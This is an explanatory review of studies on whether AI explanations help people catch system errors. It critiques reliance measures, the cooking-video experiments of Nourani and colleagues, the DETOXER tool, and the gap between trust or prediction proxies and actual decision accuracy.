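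Suppose a missed error costs *K* times as much as a wrongful rejection. With the system that is right 98 per cent of the time, copying costs 20*K* per 1,000 questions. Checking costs about 37 + 9*K*. Checking is better if *K* is more than about 3.3, despite producing more than twice as many mistakes. (This leaves out the cost of people's time.)

Unequal costs can also make an improvement look much smaller. In the original example, where the system is right 80 per cent of the time, setting *K* at 10 gives a cost of 101 units without explanations, from 11 wrongful rejections and nine missed errors. With explanations, three wrongful rejections and nine missed errors cost 93. Mistakes fall by 40 per cent, but the cost falls by only 8 per cent. If people had instead used their better sensitivity to catch about 16 errors while still rejecting 11 right answers, the cost would have fallen to about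 53.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest another way to give the two kinds of mistake different weights, using measures called F-scores. An F-score combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that people accept. Researchers can put more weight on the first share if missed errors are worse. But the result is still a single number, and it can rise even when people catch no more errors. In the invented example, an F-score with this kind of weighting, F0.5, rises from 0.88 to 0.91 only because people accept more right answers.

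### Asking for the person's answer first

Many researchers say they want people to show "appropriate reliance" on a system. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that the term has no settled definition, but a common one is that people agree with the system when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. The four outcomes and the rates *r* and *a* follow this definition.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that someone can agree with a system without relying on it. If a person already thinks a vegetable is a carrot and the system also labels it a carrot, the system may have had no influence. Likewise, one person might accept a wrong answer because the system's advice led them to abandon the right one, while another would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically as well as for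 measurement.

To separate these cases, they ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. They then count only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switched to the system's answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the system was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of those where their first answer was right and the system was wrong.

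They tried these measures in an experiment on hotel reviews, with 200 participants recruited online. Each participant judged whether 16 reviews were genuine or fake, saw the system's advice on each, and could then change their answer. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the system most. The system was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them.

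Relative AI reliance rose from 29.59 per cent without highlights to 38.87 per cent with them, a barely significant change. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.87 to 69.45 per cent, but not significantly. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations reduced underreliance without making people follow advice indiscriminately. They also read the high self-reliance without highlights as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice.

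The second reading is doubtful. Without highlights, people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in about 28 per cent of cases (100 minus 71.87), and a wrong answer for right advice in about 30 per cent. They were almost equally unwilling to change their minds whether the advice was good or bad, so their high self-reliance looks more like stubbornness than judgement. With highlights, they switched to wrong advice in about 31 per cent of cases and to right advice in about 39 per cent. This wider gap would fit an improved ability to tell good advice from bad, but the two measures were tested separately, which doesn't show whether the gap widened by more than chance.

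Accuracy stayed below 57 per cent in both groups. It fell from 55.5 per cent before the advice to 53.9 per cent after it among people without highlights, and rose from 53.9 to 56.3 per cent among people with them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports no improvement in any form of reliance from explanations based on features, examples or both.

Asking for a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many people who use AI at work see its recommendation straight away, and that people who commit to an answer may become anchored to it. In data they used from an experiment on recognising everyday images, people who answered first followed the AI less often and gave less accurate final answers than people who saw its answer immediately. The request may therefore change the behaviour being studied. Studies that ask for a first answer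 also need more trials, because they discard every case where the person and the system agree at the start. In the hotel experiment, each person probably supplied only about four cases for each measure.

The discarded cases matter a great deal for catching errors. Suppose the system mistakes an orange for a carrot, and a viewer glancing at the same clip makes the same mistake. A low score for "carrot" might lead the viewer to look again and notice the orange. Explanation interfaces are meant to prompt such corrections, but neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures would count this one. The missed-error rate would, so a study that collects first answers should report that rate too.

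### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system gets 80 of 100 questions right and a person using it gets 75, with 16 missed errors and nine wrongful rejections. The person would have done better by copying all the system's answers, which suggests they relied on it too little. But most of their mistakes were missed errors, which suggests they relied on it too much.

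Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. It sees the case, the person's own answer and the system's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the one more likely to be right. This gives the highest score anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers. The lowest sensible score comes from always following the system or always following the person, whichever does better on average. The difference between the two scores is the most that people and the system could gain by working together.

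People usually do worse than the ideal decision-maker, and Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. They measure how often people choose the system's answer when it differs from their own, then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would score if it had to choose the system's answer equally often but could pick the best cases for doing so. The difference between this score and the ideal decision-maker's unrestricted score is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall. The rest of the shortfall is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the system in the wrong cases.

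Using this division, Guo and colleagues reached a different conclusion about an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more than the ideal decision-maker would, but correcting this would have gained them almost nothing. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations didn't significantly reduce either kind of loss. An interface that only made people more sceptical would therefore hardly have helped.

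The method can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the system was much more accurate than the participants, so even an ideal decision-maker who saw both answers would have done only slightly better than someone who copied the system.

Besides counting right and wrong answers, researchers using the framework have to assign a value to each outcome, which lets them treat some mistakes as worse than others. They need people's answers without the system as well as their final ones. They also have to estimate how likely each answer is to be right in each case, which is difficult when every review or video is different. If they treat the observed results as certain, the ideal decision-maker is given too much information and its score comes out too high. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a second, lower estimate by grouping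 similar cases.

An explanation can help people get closer to the ideal score, for instance by showing them where in a video to look. It can't raise that score, because it is derived from the case and the system's answer, and a perfect reasoner would already have extracted everything useful from those.

Participants in the query experiment saw the system's answer before they gave their own, and neither Schemmer and colleagues' measures nor Guo and colleagues' framework can make up for that. The no-AI group shows how often people answer wrongly without help, but not what a participant who accepted a wrong "yes" would have answered alone.

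## Reviewing a collection of videos freely: the kitchen-policy experiment

In the query experiment, participants saw one video, one question and one answer at a time, so they all encountered the system's mistakes. Someone who reviews a whole collection has to decide what to search for and which videos to open, and can miss an error by never opening the video that contains it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues studied this kind of review in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), using a version of the same cooking system. They also tested whether it matters if people first see the system perform well or badly.

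The researchers also changed the task because the query experiment had found no differences in people's mental models of the system. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), a longer journal version of the kitchen study, Nourani and colleagues suggest that people need to explore a system freely and at their own pace before they can form a mental model of it.

### Nine policies and 30 videos

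The researchers recruited 116 university students, who took part online for class credit. A tutorial video introduced an imaginary restaurant owner who wanted to know whether her employees had followed the kitchen's rules over the past week. Her surveillance footage consisted of 30 cooking videos, six for each day from Monday to Friday, each showing one person preparing one food.

Participants answered yes or no to whether the staff had followed each of nine policies, such as "Employees must not use pineapples more than 3 days a week". To find out, they built queries to search the videos. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), an early short report on the study, gives the example of a search for somebody peeling an onion at any location. The system returned 10 matching videos and 20 non-matching ones. Each video appeared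 as a thumbnail that participants could click to open.

The system sorted the videos into two lists, and participants had to work out what the lists meant for the policy. Because the system gave no answer about the policy that a person could accept or reject, the researchers couldn't measure agreement directly. They instead scored people on task error, the share of policies participants judged wrongly.

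Four policies concerned things the system recognised well, such as carrots, and four concerned things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. For the badly recognised things, it often returned videos that didn't belong or failed to return a video that broke the rule. The ninth policy, which required employees to wash their hands as soon as they entered the kitchen, was an attention check. The videos clearly showed that the kitchen didn't always follow this rule, but a student who hadn't watched them might assume it did, as any kitchen would. The researchers excluded six students who failed the check, which left 110.

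The researchers gave explanations to 54 of the students and none to the other 56. They also listed the four strong policies first for 57 students and the four weak ones first for 53, always with the attention check in the middle. Each of the four combinations of explanation and order had between 26 and 29 students.

Students with explanations saw all three explanatory elements whenever they opened a video, while the others saw only the video and whether the system had counted it as a match. Thumbnails showed the frame most relevant to the query for students with explanations and the middle frame of the video for the others, although the 2020 report describes the same main page for everyone. A still picture of the right moment can answer a question before anyone opens the video, so the comparison may partly have tested the effect of better thumbnails.

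### What explanations and order changed

The researchers expected explanations to reduce task error and weaken any effect of first impressions, but found no significant evidence of either. In the table, partial η² is the share of the variation in scores associated with one factor, after excluding the variation due to the other factor.

| Measure | Explanations against none | Strengths first against weaknesses first |
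|---|---|---|
| Task error | No significant difference | More errors (F(1, 106) = 6.55, partial η² = 0.058) |
| Time on the task | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Queries per policy | Fewer (F(1, 106) = 4.94, partial η² = 0.045) | No significant difference |
| Reported use of explanations | Does not apply | More use (F(1, 156) = 4.76, partial η² = 0.030) |

The paper shows average task error only in a chart, but the test result implies that the two order groups differed by about half a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, a random student who saw strengths first would have made more errors than a random student who saw weaknesses first about 63 per cent of the time. The researchers found no interaction between order and explanations, so there is no sign that explanations reduced the effect of order. But with about 55 students in each group, the study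 could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

Students with explanations ran fewer queries per policy but reached similar accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that explanations made these students more efficient. The students didn't finish significantly sooner, so they may have used the time they saved to read explanations. The more relevant thumbnails could also have made some searches unnecessary.

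Students reported using the video segments more than the other two explanatory elements and rated them more helpful. The type of element accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in reported use and 11 per cent of the variation in helpfulness ratings. This fits the navigation explanation for the query experiment's results.

The finding that students used explanations more if they saw strengths first is less secure. The 54 students with explanations each rated three elements, and the analysis treated the 162 ratings as if they came from 162 different people. The test had 156 degrees of freedom, which is 162 minus the six averages being compared. But each student saw the policies in only one order, so there were only 54 independent cases. The p-value was about 0.03, and the result might not be statistically significant in a test that counted each student once.

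These results appear in several papers, but researchers ran the experiment only once. The 2020 report and the 2021 paper give the same test results for task error and for use of explanations, to the second decimal place, and the 2022 version openly repeats the earlier findings.

The papers give different numbers of students. Nourani and colleagues reported in 2020 that they recruited 120 and kept 114, but their tests have 106 degrees of freedom, which with four groups means 110 students. The four extra students were all in the groups that saw weaknesses first. The 2022 version gives two different results for queries per policy, one that fits 110 students and another that fits 114. Both are significant, so the discrepancy probably matters little, but none of the papers explains it.

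### Was it automation bias?

Nourani and colleagues think that students who saw the system's strengths first came to trust it and kept trusting it when it failed, and that students who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves. Consistent with this, students who saw weaknesses first later underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at, which suggests that their bad first impression lasted. The researchers also cite an experiment by Kim, Yang and Zhang, in which early errors reduced people's reliance on an algorithm while later errors did so only temporarily.

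But none of the published measures shows that students who saw the system's strengths first checked its answers less, as automation bias would imply. They didn't run significantly fewer queries or finish significantly faster. Roy and colleagues argue that if these students took the same time and still made more errors, they must have examined the system's output less critically. But the students might equally have checked just as hard, with less success.

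Students who saw the system's strengths first used the explanations more, which Nourani and colleagues take as a sign of overreliance. However, students had to open videos to use the bars and scores, so more use suggests more checking, if anything. Greater use of explanations also can't explain why order seems to have affected students who had none.

The papers report only one task error for all the policies together, so the extra errors could have been on the strong policies or the weak ones. Separate figures would be the most useful addition, because overreliance should cause errors mainly on the weak policies, where the system's lists were misleading. A student who trusted the lists on a strong policy would usually get the right answer.

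Fatigue could produce the same result without any change in students' trust in the system. Students who met strengths first reached the hard policies last, after perhaps 10 minutes on an unsupervised task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fresh students get 10 per cent of strong policies and 30 per cent of weak ones wrong, and that tired students get 15 and 50 per cent wrong. Students who start with the strong policies then average 30 per cent wrong (from 10 and 50), while those who start with the weak ones average 22.5 per cent (from 30 and 15).

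Separate error rates for strong and weak policies would not rule out fatigue, because tired students would also do worst on the weak policies. The researchers' records of what students did on the site might show whether those who met strengths first opened fewer videos when they reached the weak policies, but fatigue could also explain that. A new experiment could test for fatigue by having one group spend 10 minutes on an unrelated task before starting on the weak policies. If these students did as badly on them as students who had just seen the system succeed, fatigue would be the likelier cause.

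The experiment also controlled order only through the sequence of the list, and students could answer the policies in any order. In pilot tests, people had worked from top to bottom, and the tutorial video encouraged this, but the papers don't report how many students did so in the experiment itself. This is a fairly minor problem, because if many students had jumped around, the groups would have had more similar experiences, which would normally make an effect of order harder to find.

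It is less certain what "meeting weaknesses first" meant in practice, because the researchers chose the policies but students chose the queries and the videos. A student who searched for pineapples and never opened a result would have encountered one of the system's weaknesses without noticing it.

Whatever caused the effect, it makes training people to use such a system difficult, because starting with strengths led to more errors and starting with weaknesses led people to underrate the system. Nourani and colleagues recommend starting mostly with strengths but including occasional errors and explaining why each one happened. Roy and colleagues recommend a balanced view of strengths and weaknesses from the beginning. The experiment tested neither recommendation, since every student got one kind of policy first and the other kind last. In *User Profiling in Human-AI Design*, Nourani, Hashky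 and Ragan (2024) again gave people positive or negative first impressions. They argue that surveying users about their attitudes to technology could work better against such biases than using one remedy for everyone.

### How an error escapes

One of the policies was "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". A student might check it by searching for somebody cutting a carrot at any location. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system returns eight matching videos and 22 non-matching ones. The student opens all eight matches. One shows a cook cutting a cucumber, so the student has caught a false positive and ignores it. The other seven show a cook cutting a carrot on a rectangular board.

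Suppose that on Wednesday someone cut a carrot on a round board, and the system mistook the carrot for an orange. That video is among the 22 non-matches. The student has checked every match and even found one of the system's mistakes, so it seems reasonable to answer that the staff followed the policy. That answer is wrong because the student never saw the carrot video, which is a false negative.

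No explanation in the eight opened videos could have revealed this. Wednesday's video does have a useful explanation. A bar would probably mark the moment when somebody cuts an "orange" on a round board, and "carrot" might come second on the list of combinations. But the student would have to open the video to see this, and the system has just marked it as not matching.

Opening a few non-matches at random wouldn't help much. A student who opened five of the 22 would have about a 23 per cent chance of opening the right one. Watching all 22 in full, at about two minutes each, would take about three-quarters of an hour, whereas the students in the experiment took about 20 minutes to judge all nine policies.

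A better method is to search again with a different query. If the location menu lists round boards separately, a search for someone cutting anything on a round board would find Wednesday's video, as long as the system recognised the cutting and the board. This makes it harder to interpret why students with explanations made fewer queries. They may have needed fewer searches to reach the same answer, or they may have skipped a search that would have exposed a mistake.

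Some policies are more vulnerable to false negatives than others. The carrot policy says "only", so a single counterexample breaks it, and the system can hide that counterexample by failing to match one video. For the pineapple policy, false positives matter too. If the staff used pineapples on three days and the system mistook a cucumber for a pineapple on a fourth, they would seem to have broken the rule. A student could discover this by opening the fourth day's match. (A false negative could still hide a real fourth day.)

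Nourani and colleagues expected students to miss many false negatives, because most searches returned fewer matches than non-matches, which made the matches quicker to check. They suspect this is why students' knowledge of the system's weaknesses didn't differ between the groups. Their measure of the system's accuracy also left out false negatives, since it counted only how many of the system's matches were correct. They did not report how many false negatives students missed or how many non-matching videos students opened.

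The bars and scores can help only with errors that a person's own searching turns up. They may therefore make little difference to the final judgement about a policy, even if they work as well on an open video as they did in the query experiment.

### A view of the whole model

In response, the researchers built a tool that shows how the model behaves across all the videos, not only the one a person has opened. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *DETOXER*, describe it as a way for developers to find faults in a model. They wanted it to draw equal attention to false positives and false negatives. They give the example of surveillance cameras, where missing malicious activity does more harm than a false alarm.

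DETOXER's screen has three parts:

- **The whole collection.** A panel on the right gives the model's overall accuracy and its rates of false positives and false negatives. Two bar charts show the same error rates for each object.
- **Each video.** A list on the left gives the five most relevant labels the model detected in each video, along with that video's error rates.
- **Each moment.** Under the open video is a stack of heat maps, one for each label. These are strips that run the length of the video, with colours that show how confident the model is, second by second, that the label applies.

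If carrots are visible in 200 frames and the model misses them in 60, for example, its false negative rate for carrots is 30 per cent.

The heat maps can reveal a false negative because they show every label, whatever the user searched for. In one of the paper's examples, a person is cutting a potato. The strips for "cut" and "cutting board" show that the model detected both, but the strip for "potato" is blank for stretches of the video. Someone who is cutting must be cutting something, so at least one of the labels must be wrong. A student checking the carrot policy could use the maps similarly, by looking for videos in which somebody cuts food on a round board and seeing whether the model identified the food correctly.

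The maps also show when the model nearly recognised something. For instance, it often failed to report bowls, but the researchers found stretches in the maps where its confidence in "bowl" was between about 0.2 and 0.6. The kitchen-policy interface would have put such a video among the non-matches.

Most of the evidence that DETOXER helps people find errors comes from two case studies. Roy and colleagues say that an experienced machine-learning designer from the research team used the tool in both. In the cooking videos, the designer found that the model often detected pineapples that weren't there because it mistook cucumbers for them. The maps also showed that the model detected actions such as cutting and peeling in fragments of a second or two, although such actions usually last longer.

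The second case study used six videos of laboratory experiments. The model was about 84 per cent accurate on these videos, but it missed salt bottles about 70 per cent of the time. The designer traced this to moments when somebody was getting a pipette and a salt bottle was present. In those moments, the model left out the salt bottle with a probability of 0.98.

These are real faults, and some would be hard to find by opening one video at a time. But the designer belonged to the team that built the model and the tool, and nobody did the same job without the tool for comparison. The case studies show that an expert can find errors with DETOXER, but not how many more errors it helps people find or whether it would help someone like the students in the kitchen-policy experiment.

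Nourani and colleagues also asked 15 computing students to look for errors with the tool for 30 minutes while thinking aloud. About 40 per cent said the heat maps drew their attention to both kinds of error, but there was no comparison group, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the students found. About two-thirds examined individual videos and relied on the information specific to each one, although the screen also showed error rates for every object. Only 13 per cent began with the panel on the whole collection to decide where to look, and another 20 per cent switched between approaches.

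The restaurant owner would also have trouble with DETOXER's error rates. The tool calculates them by comparing the model's labels with the correct ones, which annotators had already supplied for the cooking videos. Nobody would have labelled last week's surveillance footage, so she would have to rely on error rates from older videos and hope they still applied. The colours in the heat maps come from the model's probabilities and need no correct labels, so she could still use them to look for a cook who seems to be cutting nothing.

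## Measuring understanding, confidence and trust

Many studies of explanations ask people to predict what the system will answer, to estimate how often it is right, or to rate their confidence, their trust or the helpfulness of the explanations, but never count the errors people catch. Such questions are easy to add to an experiment, and they are reasonable, since someone who understands a system ought to know when to doubt it. Both cooking-video studies used some of these measures and also recorded people's errors, so we can check whether the two were related.

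### Predicting the system's answers

In a prediction task, people see new cases without the system's output and guess its answers. Researchers use the scores to test people's mental models of the system. For example, someone who has learned that the system confuses oranges with carrots should expect it to wrongly answer "yes" when the question is about a carrot and the video shows an orange.

People can score well at predicting a system's answers without knowing when it makes mistakes. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who assumes it is always right and judges every video correctly will predict 80 per cent of its answers. People can also catch errors they could not have predicted by watching the right clip.

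In the query experiment, the three groups that had seen the system's answers then made predictions for 20 new questions about four new videos, this time without answers, explanations or feedback. Nourani and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' predictions (F(2, 115) = 0.64), and the type of explanation accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation. True explanations had reduced people's errors and false ones had increased them, but neither effect carried over to prediction. The researchers suspect that people had too little to learn from, which is plausible because they had seen the system make only four mistakes.

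In the kitchen-policy experiment, students saw three queries with four still pictures each and predicted whether the system would count each picture as a match. Students who saw explanations got 59.9 per cent right, and those who didn't got 60.1 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The spread of the scores makes a true benefit of more than about five percentage points unlikely, so this is fairly good evidence that explanations did little to help students predict the system's answers.

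Twelve predictions are too few to show which students understood the system best. The standard deviation of the scores was about 13 percentage points with explanations and 15 without. If every student had a 60 per cent chance of predicting correctly on every picture, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points. Finding out whether students with better mental models made fewer errors would require a much longer test.

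### Estimating how often the system is right

People's estimates of a system's accuracy show whether they have a realistic idea of its overall quality. Like other studies, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* also treats these estimates as an indirect measure of trust. In signal detection terms, a good estimate can help people decide how suspicious to be, but it can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because they may know that 20 of 100 answers are wrong without knowing which 20.

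In the query experiment, Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy implicitly, as the share of the 20 new questions a participant expected the system to answer correctly, and explicitly, by asking participants to estimate its accuracy as a percentage. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups (F(2, 115) = 0.40 and 1.9). This may be partly because participants saw the correct answer after every question in the main task, so even those without explanations could keep a rough count of the system's mistakes.

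In the kitchen-policy experiment, students used a slider to estimate how accurately the system detected things such as carrots and pineapples. Nourani and colleagues compared these estimates with the share of the system's matches that were correct. Students who saw the system's weaknesses first underestimated its strengths compared with students who saw its strengths first (F(1, 106) = 6.24, partial η² = 0.056). They were also less confident in their estimates (F(1, 106) = 3.94, partial η² = 0.036). Explanations had no significant effect on the estimates or on confidence in them.

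These same students made fewer task errors, even though they had a less accurate picture of the system's strengths. One possible reason is that some inaccurate estimates are harmless. A student who underestimates how well the system finds carrots may waste a few minutes on extra checks, while one who overestimates how well it finds pineapples may accept a wrong list.

For the things the system recognised badly, neither order nor explanations made a significant difference to students' estimates. But the measure may have hidden some differences. The researchers averaged each student's errors, and their chart shows overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. If they averaged the signed figures, a student who rated one item 30 points too high and another 30 points too low would have an average error of zero.

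### Do explanations change perceived accuracy?

Roy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations change how accurate people think a system is. When the system is highly accurate and the task relatively easy, they write, explanations narrow the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. When the system is not accurate, explanations widen the gap by making people overestimate its accuracy.

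None of the tests in their paper supports this. For the query experiment, they report only error, time and agreement. For the kitchen-policy experiment, they report how the order of the policies affected accuracy estimates, but not how explanations did. The fuller accounts of the two experiments do compare estimates with and without explanations, and found no significant difference in either.

The lesson is about more and less accurate systems, but neither experiment compared the two. The students' estimates for the things the system recognised badly come closest to testing the lesson's second half. If that half is right, explanations should have inflated those estimates, but there is no significant sign that they did. The cat-and-dog experiment did vary accuracy, but sensible explanations didn't raise students' opinion of the classifier there either.

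Roy and colleagues may have had agreement in mind, since people with true explanations agreed with the system more often in the query experiment. But someone can accept more answers because a clip confirmed each one, without thinking more highly of the system overall. The lesson is still a hypothesis for now, though it could be true, because experiments of this size can miss modest effects.

### Confidence

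Confidence ratings are useful only alongside a record of how often people were right. Students in the kitchen-policy experiment rated their confidence in each of 12 predictions as low or high. Those with explanations were more confident (F(1, 106) = 4.12, p < 0.05), although their predictions were no better. Nourani and colleagues call this overconfidence and warn that explanations may make people believe they understand a model when they don't.

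The effect of explanations on confidence depended on whether students saw the system's strengths or weaknesses first (F(1, 106) = 5.20 for the interaction). Students who saw weaknesses first and had no explanations were less confident than each of the other three groups. Among students who saw strengths first, explanations made no significant difference. Explanations seem to have removed a doubt that the system's early failures had created, though that doubt was reasonable for people who were right only 60 per cent of the time.

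It is hard to say how overconfident the students were, because "high" doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. The paper also doesn't report whether predictions marked "high" were right more often than those marked "low". If they were, the ratings would still be informative, even if the students used "high" too freely. Students rated their confidence in their predictions about the system, not in their verdicts on the kitchen policies, so we can't conclude that explanations made anyone surer of a wrong verdict.

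### Trust and helpfulness

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may trust a system highly without assessing its advice, or distrust it but have to use it. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

Researchers measure trust and reliance differently. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a systematic review presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, started from 26,290 records and included 229 full texts. Its preliminary analyses found that studies usually measure trust by asking people about it. The questions vary substantially and seldom come from a standard scale, so two studies that both report "more trust" may have measured different things. Studies often measure reliance through behaviour, for instance by calculating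 the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the system's. If someone first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150, the weight is 0.5. Like agreement, the weight rises when people follow the advice more closely, whether the advice is good or bad.

The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) counted 60 studies that measured trust with surveys or questionnaires and 30 that used methods such as interviews and observation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 27 studies that measured whether explanations were useful to people and 23 that measured how well people did the task, but only two that measured reliance.

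Ratings can change a lot with the interface. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with an AI's help, and average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. This increase doesn't show whether a bank's staff would catch more bad recommendations.

Some researchers now measure behaviour because they think self-reports are unreliable. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured "demonstrated trust", meaning how often people relied on the system. It tested explanations that give ranges of input values that would have changed the output. These increased reliance compared with no explanation, but not when the researchers hid key features from participants. Behaviour is harder to misreport than an attitude, but greater reliance doesn't mean that people were better at judging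 when to rely on the system.

Helpfulness ratings mainly show what people like to use. They can show a designer that people prefer video segments to component scores, as students in the kitchen-policy experiment did. The ratings are weaker evidence that an explanation works. People in the query experiment rated true explanations as significantly more helpful than false ones, but the ratings alone couldn't show whether either kind improved or worsened their answers.

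### Comparing the substitutes with a real decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether prediction tasks and ratings show how well people perform when they make their own decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each plate's nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75 per cent of the time.

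Each participant who got explanations saw two kinds, one in each half of the session. One kind showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Either could reveal a mistake. For example, the AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the plates shown as similar revealed the error.

In the first experiment, 183 people saw the explanations and the true fat content, and predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 had the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

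| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Making one's own decision** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Someone who ran only the first experiment would have concluded that both kinds of explanation helped people understand the AI equally well, and that people preferred the similar plates. When people made their own decisions, they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught significantly more errors with the similar plates (p = 0.01). The questions were yes/no, so people missed 37 per cent of the errors with similar plates and 52 per cent with ingredient lists.

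People rejected slightly more right answers with similar plates than with ingredient lists (22 per cent against 19), but they also seem to have been somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The averages give a *d′* of about 1.10 with similar plates and 0.83 with ingredient lists. Neither explanation made people more accurate than the AI. Participants with explanations got 74 per cent of questions right overall, and they would have got 75 per cent by copying every recommendation.

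Buçinca and colleagues think the difference between the two experiments comes from mental effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its decision, but they can judge a plate of food without looking at the explanation. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people in the second may have accepted the recommendation without studying the explanation.

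A small follow-up study gives this some support. Eleven people thought aloud while making their own decisions, which presumably forced them to attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction experiment. Asking people to think aloud can therefore change the behaviour a researcher wants to observe.

The two main experiments differed in other ways, however. Only the first gave people the true fat content, and the explanations were worded slightly differently. The differences in trust were small, at most a quarter of a point. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

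Higher trust ratings sometimes went with better accuracy. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they also got more questions right (74 per cent against 68). The difference in accuracy is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test seems to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Still, trust and accuracy rose together when the researchers added explanations. They did not rise together when the researchers compared one kind of explanation with another, which is a choice designers often have to make.

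Buçinca and colleagues cite Green and Chen, who found that people who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. They also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that people trusted a biased model almost 10 times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

### What a study can conclude

A single study can use several measures. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, measured understanding, trust, performance, reliance and appropriate reliance separately. The table shows what researchers can claim from each substitute measure if they did not record the errors people caught.

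| Measure | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | People can anticipate the system's behaviour, provided they do better than someone who expects it always to be right | Whether they use this knowledge when they make their own decisions |
| Estimated accuracy | People know roughly how often the system fails, or on what kinds of thing | Whether they can tell that a particular answer is wrong |
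| Confidence | People know when they are likely to be right, provided their confident answers are more often correct | Whether they understand the system, if the study reports only average confidence |
| Trust rating | People have a favourable attitude to the system and may be willing to use it | Whether the system deserves it, and which answers they will accept |
| Helpfulness rating | People like an explanation or believe it helped them | Whether it improved their answers |

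## Designing a comparison that can answer the question

A study that counts missed errors directly can still mislead. The groups may differ in more than the explanations, the few wrong answers in the test may be unusual, or the study may have too few participants to detect a benefit. Researchers make most of the design choices behind these problems before the study starts and can seldom correct them afterwards.

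### Comparison groups

Most designers are choosing between a system with explanations and the same system without them. The main comparison is therefore between people who see the answer alone and people who see it with an explanation, and everything else on the screen should be identical. The kitchen-policy experiment didn't meet this condition, because students who saw explanations also got more relevant thumbnails.

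A group with no AI shows whether the system helps at all. In the query experiment, this group did about as well as people who saw answers without explanations. The kitchen-policy experiment had no such group, so we can't tell whether the students would have judged the policies just as well by only watching the videos.

Researchers can score the system on its own without participants. An open-ended task doesn't come with such a score, but they could calculate one by running the most obvious query for each policy and accepting the lists it returns. Students who scored lower than this would have done better to accept the system's answers without checking them.

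A study can test whether an explanation's content matters by giving one group false explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, in which one group saw highlights on random words. Compared with no explanation, real highlights raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 13), and random ones raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so the choice of words may have added little or nothing. Without the random group, a reader would have credited all 10 points to the explanations' content.

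In the query experiment, Nourani and colleagues screened out any false explanation that marked a useful part of the video, whereas a random explanation would sometimes have marked the right moment. The gap in results between true and false explanations therefore combines the benefit of the true ones with the harm of the false ones. Comparing true explanations with the answer-only group gives a fairer measure of the benefit.

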